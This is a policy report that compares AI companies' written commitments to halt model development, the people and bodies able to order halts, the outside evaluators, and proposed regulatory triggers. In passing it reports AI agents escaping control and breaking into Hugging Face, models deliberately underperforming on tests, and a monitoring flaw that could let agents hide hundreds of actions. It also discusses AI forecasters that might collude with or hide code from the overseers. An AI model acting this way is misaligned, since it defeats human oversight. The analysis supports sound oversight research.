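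The easiest change for a company is to discourage waivers, which takes only one sentence in the halt rule. That sentence could require the company to send every waiver, with the reasons and the test result, to named outsiders before work continues. METR's original proposal included a similar duty for companies that invoked its exception for reckless competitors. How strongly the duty discourages waivers depends on who receives the notice. An ethics committee can withdraw its approval of a trial, while an outside adviser with no power over an AI company can only object.

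## What AI companies' written rules commit them to

OpenAI has promised in writing to "halt further development" of a sufficiently dangerous model until it has worked out how to contain it. Most of Google DeepMind's conditions apply to releasing a model, and few apply to training one. Meta had promised to "stop development", but it deleted those words from the promise in 2026. All three companies judge for themselves whether a model has become that dangerous, and their rules leave them plenty of room to decide that it has not.

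### What the current texts require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels of ability in each area. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union.

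Google DeepMind and Meta replaced their frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version in two years and uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its main thresholds. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts from catastrophes it wants to prevent and assesses how much a model would contribute to them.

| Text | Trigger | Required action | Resume condition | Changing the rule |
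|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Model reaches a Critical level, going by tests and "holistic judgment" | "halt further development" | OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Executives decide after internal advice; review "at least once a year" |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | "the model is not deployed" | Further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" | Legal staff oversee changes and publish major ones "within 30 days of the update" |
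| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a capability level | No general release; further training depends only on security | Google judges the remaining risk "acceptable" | Internal bodies review the text "at least once a year" |
| Meta | Model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | Hold back development or release | Safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated" | Review "at least annually" |

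OpenAI could end its halt once it had specified adequate safeguards, even if no one had built them yet. In the same document, OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development. That would require working safeguards, but OpenAI does not make them a condition for lifting the halt. Meta's condition is stricter on this point because the company must also implement and check its safeguards.

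OpenAI used to have a stricter condition too. OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's Paris summit that it could continue developing only models that scored High or below after mitigation. The company now has to produce a plan rather than a lower score. It changed the condition because it had come to regard retesting a model with its safeguards switched on as a flawed way to measure them. A model may refuse the test's questions without being any harder to misuse.

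But OpenAI did not replace the score with another measure of success. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes OpenAI for generally not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", but welcomes the new attention to models that act against their developer's wishes during internal use.

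A halt during training also requires someone to test the model during training. OpenAI tests every major model before release, but it applies the framework to an unfinished model only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A team optimistic enough to expect no danger until training ends would therefore schedule no formal test before then, so no test result could trigger a halt during training.

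The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework* but requires a weaker response. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s top tier for hacking repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical definition almost word for word. But when the risk is too high, it requires OpenAI to withhold the model from release and doesn't include the promise to halt development. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and says that framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the halt is one of those practices, a regulator may find it hard to enforce.

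Google DeepMind's rules separate safeguards on how people use a model from security against theft. The company must have adequate safeguards on use before it releases a model to outsiders and, where the danger is that AI might automate AI research or escape control, before risky internal uses as well. Further training requires security against theft but not these safeguards, and the company can meet the security requirement by judging its own security adequate. If it judged otherwise, the rule implies that training should stop, but Google DeepMind never promises to stop it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but the current text supports its criticism on this point.

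Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to give warning before a model reaches one. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses it and prepares a response. If Google DeepMind concludes that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the response may be to move the alert threshold. The invented rule at the start of this report forbids such a change during a halt, when the people adjusting the limit already know which result would let them continue.

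Meta has made its trigger for a halt easier to reach, but its commitment to halt less explicit. Under version 1.1 of its earlier framework, Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk, "we will stop development". A model now counts if it contributes to a catastrophe, even if it isn't the only way to bring one about. In place of the promise to stop, the current framework refers only to a table of measures. Its introduction still makes development conditional on working safeguards, so a halt remains implied.

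xAI has issued three texts in under a year. In August 2025 xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to nothing. By 31 December xAI (2025) had brought the document into line with the new Californian law, while still planning to "continuously review and adjust" it. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) followed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and undertook to update its controls as new kinds of risk emerged. A rule under continuous adjustment can hardly bind a later decision.

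The other companies also keep control over amendments. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to adopt them. The same person makes the final decisions on individual models, so the person who would have to follow a halt rule can also change it. Changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* may become public up to 30 days after they take effect. Anthropic's 2023 policy required publication before changes took effect, which gave critics a chance to object while the old rule still applied.

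In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and would probably update its framework before it had one, so it expected to amend its rule when the rule mattered most. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought much of the text, which dated from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. By then OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, still using the existing threshold. A rewrite was partly unavoidable because OpenAI had left the Critical safeguards for later in 2025, but the people who then wrote them already had a Critical model and were under pressure to release it.

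### What the 2025 scores measure

The most detailed comparison of these texts is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They gave each company a percentage on every criterion, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement, and then combined the percentages using weights.

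Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap between that score and the median was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%.

Four of the 12 companies scored 50% on their policy for putting development on hold, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. This also weakens their halt policies, because a company that hasn't set a limit on risk can always judge the current level acceptable.

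The score for a company's hold policy is more relevant here than its overall score, which a halt rule barely affects. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company with no rule for holding development could write a perfect one and raise its overall score by only 1.5 percentage points. It could gain more by describing its audits and board in greater detail.

A low score does not prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A company with strict habits would therefore score badly if its document was vague, and an excellent published rule would earn a high score even if the company ignored it. The scoring also required judgement. The benchmark came from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Campos also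 co-wrote the comparison. Another team might have chosen different criteria or weights, but it would still have struggled to read phrases like "may consider" as a firm promise to halt.

Many of the scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have all replaced their texts since December 2025, Microsoft with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and withdrew its commitment to pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not change before that rewrite, so its 2025 assessment stayed relevant for longer. For the other companies, an old score can show what they were once willing to promise. Stelling and colleagues had noticed that some commitments were getting weaker, and that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

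### OpenAI's self-improvement trigger

OpenAI's trigger for recursive self-improvement includes a number, which makes it look almost automatic. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. If that sped up progress sharply, new dangers could appear faster than people could find and control them.

OpenAI sets the Critical level at fully automated AI research and accepts either of two signs that a model has reached it. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

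Applying the late sign requires knowing how long a generation took in 2024, which OpenAI's own example doesn't settle. The company released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in early December, announced o3 two weeks later and released it in April 2025. From the full o1 to the announcement of o3 took 15 days, while from the preview of o1 to the release of o3 took 31 weeks. One fifth of those intervals is three days and about six weeks, respectively. The figure of 20 weeks for a generation is a reasonable choice within this range of 15 days to 31 weeks.

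The next problem is deciding whether a new improvement is equivalent to the old one. A model might improve greatly at mathematics and slightly at everything else, and there is no agreed scale for combining these gains. Researchers have measured progress best in the initial and largest stage of training, but even there the uncertainty is wide. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated how long better methods take to halve the computing power needed for a given result, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If both the 2024 pace and the new pace were this uncertain, with independent errors, a measured speed-up of five times would be compatible with a true speed-up of anywhere from about two to eleven times.

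The model must also have caused the improvement. If OpenAI's progress became five times as fast while the company was buying more computers and hiring more researchers, someone would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model. If the extra computers alone had doubled the pace, the model's contribution would be a factor of 2.5, half of what the trigger requires. A researcher who doubted that the model was dangerous could honestly attribute more of the speedup to the computers.

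The speed-up must also last for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would make as much progress before the halt as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. If it means six, it would make 30 months' worth. In 2026, a critic made a similar calculation using six months, allowed for the time it takes to accelerate, and got about three years of progress. The safeguards would have to catch up with all of that progress, and the people designing them might not be working any faster than before.

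OpenAI could reply that the early sign exists to prevent this, since either sign is enough, but it attached no test to that sign. A system might run experiments better than any human researcher but choose them poorly, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that was superhuman. The same critic objected that waiting until a model is better than the best human researchers means stopping very late. The critic also objected that OpenAI had named no outside evaluator for self-improvement when it released GPT-5.5, though it had named several for biology and hacking.

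Other companies have not solved the problem either. Anthropic has used a factor of two instead of five, which would trigger sooner but is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. Google DeepMind's lower threshold refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no factor. A model reaches its higher threshold when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost. This is easier to test, because the company could at least try it on a few teams.

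In a September 2026 blog post, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision should depend on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This condition for resuming is stricter than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires only specified safeguards. But the quoted passage doesn't specify how to test whether the condition has been met or who would decide.

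### A trigger based on task length

The same critic proposed a simpler trigger. Development would halt when an independent body found that a model's time horizon had passed two months. The time horizon, which METR measures, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The critic admitted that two months was somewhat arbitrary but thought it mattered more to fix some concrete limit in advance.

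This would remove several of the judgements in OpenAI's version, including how fast AI progressed in 2024 and how much a model contributed to its successor. An outsider would take the measurement, and the halt could come before AI research was fully automated.

Nobody can yet measure a horizon of two months. METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, or about 22 times that limit. To measure that far, METR would need much longer tasks and people to do them for comparison. Having three people attempt each of 20 350-hour tasks would take 21,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. A group of evaluators could split the work, but models might have advanced by the time they finished.

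The unit also needs defining, because two months is about 350 hours of work but 1,460 hours on the clock. The critic assumed that horizons double every three and a half months. At that rate, a model starting from 16 hours would need about 16 months to reach 350 hours and 23 months to reach 1,460. A company that wanted to keep going could use the ambiguity to justify continuing for another seven months.

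Setting the limit within the reliable range would also be hard. METR had already estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, so a trigger at that level would have required an immediate halt. Some people would welcome that, but a company that does not think its current models are dangerous enough to justify stopping would not agree to it.

A better fix would be for the rule to state what happens when the test stops working. If the evaluator could not show that a model was below the limit, the company would have to treat it as above. OpenAI says it has already done something similar, treating models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Applied to time horizons, the rule would give companies a strong reason to pay for longer test tasks before they needed them. It would also cause some needless halts and tempt companies to look for an expert willing to rule the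 danger out.

### Clauses about competitors

Some of the rules get weaker if a competitor is careless. The argument for this is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. If a rival's model has no safeguards and criminals can already use it to design a weapon, strict safeguards on an equally capable model will annoy its customers without stopping many criminals.

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards only if it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause does not mention halts, but OpenAI's halt lasts until it has specified safeguards that meet the required standard, so lowering that standard could end the halt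 sooner.

The public announcement is a real constraint, for the same reason that a duty to report waivers is. However, OpenAI can also take competitors into account without having to announce it. When its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the factors it considers include the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore influence this ordinary assessment without anyone invoking the special clause.

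Google DeepMind builds the comparison with other developers into its normal rules instead of a special clause. It may count the risk of a release as low if similar models are already available with few safeguards. It may also consider its security adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. For a model that could automate the work of its own AI researchers, Google DeepMind recommends very strong security but adds that the whole field must adopt it. A thief who can't steal such a model from one company may still be able to steal one from another.

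If several companies reason like this, their safeguards can weaken together. Suppose one company blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a second blocks 95% and a third only 80%. The first could lower its rate towards 80% and still be more protective than the third, provided it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. The second could then do the same. Each might be right that its own change made little difference, yet all three would end up near the lowest standard. Stelling and colleagues warned of this kind of collective weakening. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows the process, but a company that only has to match its rivals has less protection against it.

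Optimism also makes the comparison less reliable. A company knows its own safeguards in detail but usually knows only what rivals publish about theirs. If it thinks of itself as the careful one, it will tend to assume that rivals' unpublished safeguards are poor. Rivals' models are seldom equally capable, so a company may compare its new model with a weaker one and conclude that its own model adds nothing new. An independent body that had tested both models could correct that mistake, which no company can do alone.

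### The case for leaving room for judgement

Companies have good reasons not to commit to a fixed test score. The test may measure the wrong ability, or a model may learn to do badly on it deliberately. Meta says it does not commit to a fixed set of tests because new ones keep appearing, and Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" while the science is young. Safeguards are also hard to specify in advance. Someone writing the requirements in 2023 would have known little about AI agents that spend days working on a company's computers.

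Judgement can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and if it suspects a model of hiding its abilities, it may use a deliberately high estimate instead of the score. A company that followed only the score would have to ignore an engineer's concerns whenever the score fell just below the limit. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical given so much uncertainty, though it limits what outsiders can check.

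How much good discretion does depends on who exercises it. Suppose a test score reaches the trigger 100 times, and 30 of those cases involve a truly dangerous model while the other 70 are false alarms. A company that halts every time makes 70 needless halts and misses no dangerous models. If an unbiased reviewer judges each case and is right 80% of the time, the company makes only 14 needless halts but lets 6 dangerous models through. An optimistic reviewer might correctly clear 90% of the harmless models but also clear 60% of the dangerous ones, which would mean 7 needless halts and 18 dangerous models let through. Compared with the unbiased reviewer, the optimist makes 7 fewer needless halts but lets 12 more dangerous models through.

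Current frameworks mostly let people inside the company decide whether to halt below the trigger or continue above it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that largely approves of the 2026 update, still criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A company could keep most of the benefits of a pre-committed halt rule by letting its staff halt below the trigger when worried, but requiring an outsider's agreement to continue above it. In the example, the outsider would have to review the false alarms quickly, because even needless halts would last until the review was finished.

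## Who can order a halt, and how independent they are

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to halt work on a model, and a board committee can overrule him. At Anthropic, the decision has rested with the chief executive and one other senior employee. Outside evaluators now see far more of both companies than they did a year ago, but they cannot order a halt. In most cases, regulators can act only when a model goes on the market or after it has done harm.

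### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of senior staff that reviews test results and recommends how to respond. The chief executive or his designate appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and may reappoint them. A member who kept recommending halts could therefore be dropped from the panel within a year. OpenAI also lets its leaders decide without the group's recommendation, so members cannot delay a decision by withholding one. It asks members to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", even though they may need to recommend a halt.

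The group has a little power of its own. It decides whether a doubtful case falls under the *Preparedness Framework*, and it can demand deeper tests. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, which makes it harder for the chief executive to overrule the group quietly.

The advisers depend on other staff for their evidence, and there is some doubt about how much still reaches them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Under the 2025 framework, the advisers received a report on every model the framework covered. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research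 to internal use and again before release, but says only that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisers. That could be loose drafting, or the advisers could be seeing fewer decisions than before.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for the company's restructuring. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and the full board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

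Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman had left the committee in 2024 and that its three other members also sat on OpenAI's main board. Kolter would not say then whether the committee had ever held up a model. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. He also said its requests for more information had delayed other models. His testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public.

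Those two delays are good evidence that a committee inside an AI company can hold up a release. But the public does not know which models they involved, how long they lasted or how much they cost. If they lasted only a few days, the company had little reason to resist them, and they don't show that the committee could impose a delay the company opposed.

The committee's power over training is less clear than its power to halt releases, which the memorandum mentions explicitly. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including in the development of models. Training a dangerous model would seem to be a safety matter, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words.

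A committee also can't order a halt unless it knows there is something to stop. The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious behaviour by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July agents from that test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody had, the responders on duty decided against a halt, and the committee had no chance to use its authority.

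When OpenAI's directors make safety decisions, they must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and must ignore shareholders' profits. But OpenAI's nonprofit holds a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion, which is meant to fund its charitable work. A halt that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the nonprofit about $20 billion, and a director could want to avoid that loss purely to protect the charitable work.

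Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on both boards. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only director who met that condition. OpenAI had meanwhile added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer.

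### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic's counterpart to the advisory group is one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and rewrote in February 2026, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024.

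A co-founder can probably stop a training run that a junior safety manager could not. But he also owns part of the company and helped choose its research plans, so he is nearly the opposite of the new decision-maker who did best in the experiments on failing products. An officer from outside the company would be less committed to the run, but might find it harder to get the chief executive to listen.

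The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no Anthropic shares, so they are more financially independent than OpenAI's nonprofit, which gets richer as OpenAI does. They also elect their own successors. Anthropic gave them the right to choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority, so that shareholders would not have full control.

The trustees, however, choose directors but do not run the company. If they thought a training run was dangerous, they would have to persuade the board to stop it, or replace directors and wait for the new ones to instruct the chief executive. That could easily take longer than the three weeks left in the invented example at the start of this report. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust is better suited to ensuring that the next chief executive takes halt rules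 seriously than to ordering a halt.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company but could not uphold its decision to dismiss Altman. When it dismissed him on 17 November, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not cite a dangerous model or a halt rule. A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that the dismissal was not due to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

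After four OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors had left the board.

In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist argues from episodes like this that technical staff hold the real power in AI companies because few people can do the work. One specialist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model. In principle, engineers could enforce a halt if enough of them threatened to leave unless the company stopped. Those who threatened to leave in 2023 risked little, however, because Microsoft had promised them jobs and they were trying to save a company in which they held shares.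 Engineers who wanted a halt would risk the value of their shares, and a rival that hired them would probably want them to keep building.

The episode is an imperfect test of a halt rule because dismissing a popular chief executive is far more drastic than delaying a model, and the directors gave the staff little explanation. A board with a published rule and a test score to cite would have a better chance of keeping people's support. Kolter's two delays, which nobody contested, are consistent with this. Still, the 2023 board could not enforce a decision that most of the staff and the largest investor opposed, and a long halt might well meet the same opposition.

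OpenAI's committee now has more legal support than that board had. The company must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about the agreement. A judge could confirm the committee's right to halt a release but could not prevent engineers from leaving.

### Evaluators inside the companies

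Government testers and nonprofits have examined AI models for several years, usually by invitation. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which pays for it. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. The US centre found two new vulnerabilities in one of OpenAI's products and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them, but neither institute had the power to hold the product back.

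On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to closer scrutiny by embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In November Amodei confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's evaluators had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for METR, which has the widest access.

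OpenAI had already tried a short pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Reuters described the pilot in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms of these agreements. The table compares four of these arrangements.

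| Arrangement | People and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can dispute this publicly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One person each, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI redacted |
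| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

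None of the published terms lets the evaluators stop a training run or a release. But they can make it embarrassing for a company to continue, much as a monitoring committee does in a clinical trial. METR's terms at Anthropic suit this purpose fairly well, because METR's staff could find out and say so if Anthropic passed one of its own thresholds and carried on.

OpenAI's evaluators are less likely to notice if the company fails to halt when its rules require it. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, and will see samples from different stages of the run. This is close to monitoring the run from outside, but METR's task is to study the model, not to decide whether a halt rule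 applies to it. In a second assessment, planned for early 2027, Transluce may learn how test results affect release decisions.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI called this a first phase, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it linked the work to a voluntary accord that it and other companies had signed at the White House in September. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* noted that Apollo's start date was still unknown when the agreements were announced.

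Evaluators also learn a great deal from talking with staff, which may have become harder at OpenAI. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, worried engineers may now hesitate to talk to Apollo. Apollo can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

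### What regulators and courts can stop

The European Commission has the most direct legal power over releases. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can require a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, on a company that refuses. But this power applies to the market, and a company can train a model and use it internally without selling it. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so withdrawing products from Europe would not have prevented the attack.

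Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. The law requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, so a halt rule in a framework becomes a legal duty. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalizes them for breaking a promise to halt but not for failing to make one. OpenAI omitted its own promise from the framework it wrote for SB 53. The fine is also small compared with the cost of training a single model, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Brookings article. A company that considered only the fine would therefore finish training and pay it.

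New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the auditors have to check whether a company followed its framework, they could report that it had ignored a trigger. No evaluator at OpenAI now has that task. But an annual audit would come too late to stop a training run that lasts a few months.

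A court might act sooner. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

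The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. An order to stop certain tests until OpenAI had secured them would matter far more, and a judge would be the one deciding on the halt. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

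None of these laws lets a regulator intervene in a training run because of an alarming test result. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has proposed a law that would, giving the regulator power to block training, internal use and release.

### Abaluck's forecasting trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving outsiders control of both the trigger for a halt and the decision to order one. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as forecasters. The models would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company went ahead with its current plans.

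If the estimate passed a set level, the regulator would pause development of the most advanced models and people would carry out a thorough audit. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The same measure would start and end the halt, so nobody at the company would have to judge whether its new safeguards were good enough. A forecast can also give warning before a model has the dangerous ability, whereas most existing rules take effect only after a test shows it.

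Each question must be as exact as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a future model before June 2028 without stronger protection against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that the model plays a substantial part in an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

To protect companies' secrets, the forecasters would run on sealed computers and release only probabilities, along with explanations that regulators alone could read. Because the forecasters might collude with the models they were watching, Abaluck would use forecasters from several developers and not tell the companies which ones. A company that deliberately hid information could lose its permission to train models, and its staff could face criminal charges. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent an AI model from hiding code from the forecasters.

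It is not yet clear that AI models can forecast well enough. Abaluck compared forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The best models of 2025–26 scored about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than people with a proven record of good forecasts. He would add forecasts from such people until the models caught up, and test the models on frequent events such as release dates and benchmark scores.

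A model's success at forecasting frequent events would not prove much about its forecasts of rare ones. If an event has a true probability p and a model forecasts f, the error worsens the model's expected score by (f − p)². A model that puts a 5% risk at 1% therefore loses only 0.0016 points. In Abaluck's data, two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed by about 0.015, nine times as much. A model could be among the best forecasters and still underestimate the risk of a catastrophe fivefold.

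Someone also has to choose the level of risk that triggers a pause. Abaluck thinks a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require action, but leaves the right threshold for separate study. He suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. That could understate the overall risk. If three independent disasters each had a 4% chance, the headline figure would be 4%, although the chance of at least one would be 11.5%.

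### Whether outsiders know enough and stay independent

The work done so far suggests that capable outsiders learn a company's systems quickly when they have access, though companies can object that outsiders do not understand those systems well enough to stop them. In three weeks, two visiting researchers at OpenAI found several new weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from it. But judging whether a whole training run is safe to continue is harder than finding a flaw, and there is far more to read than two people can manage.

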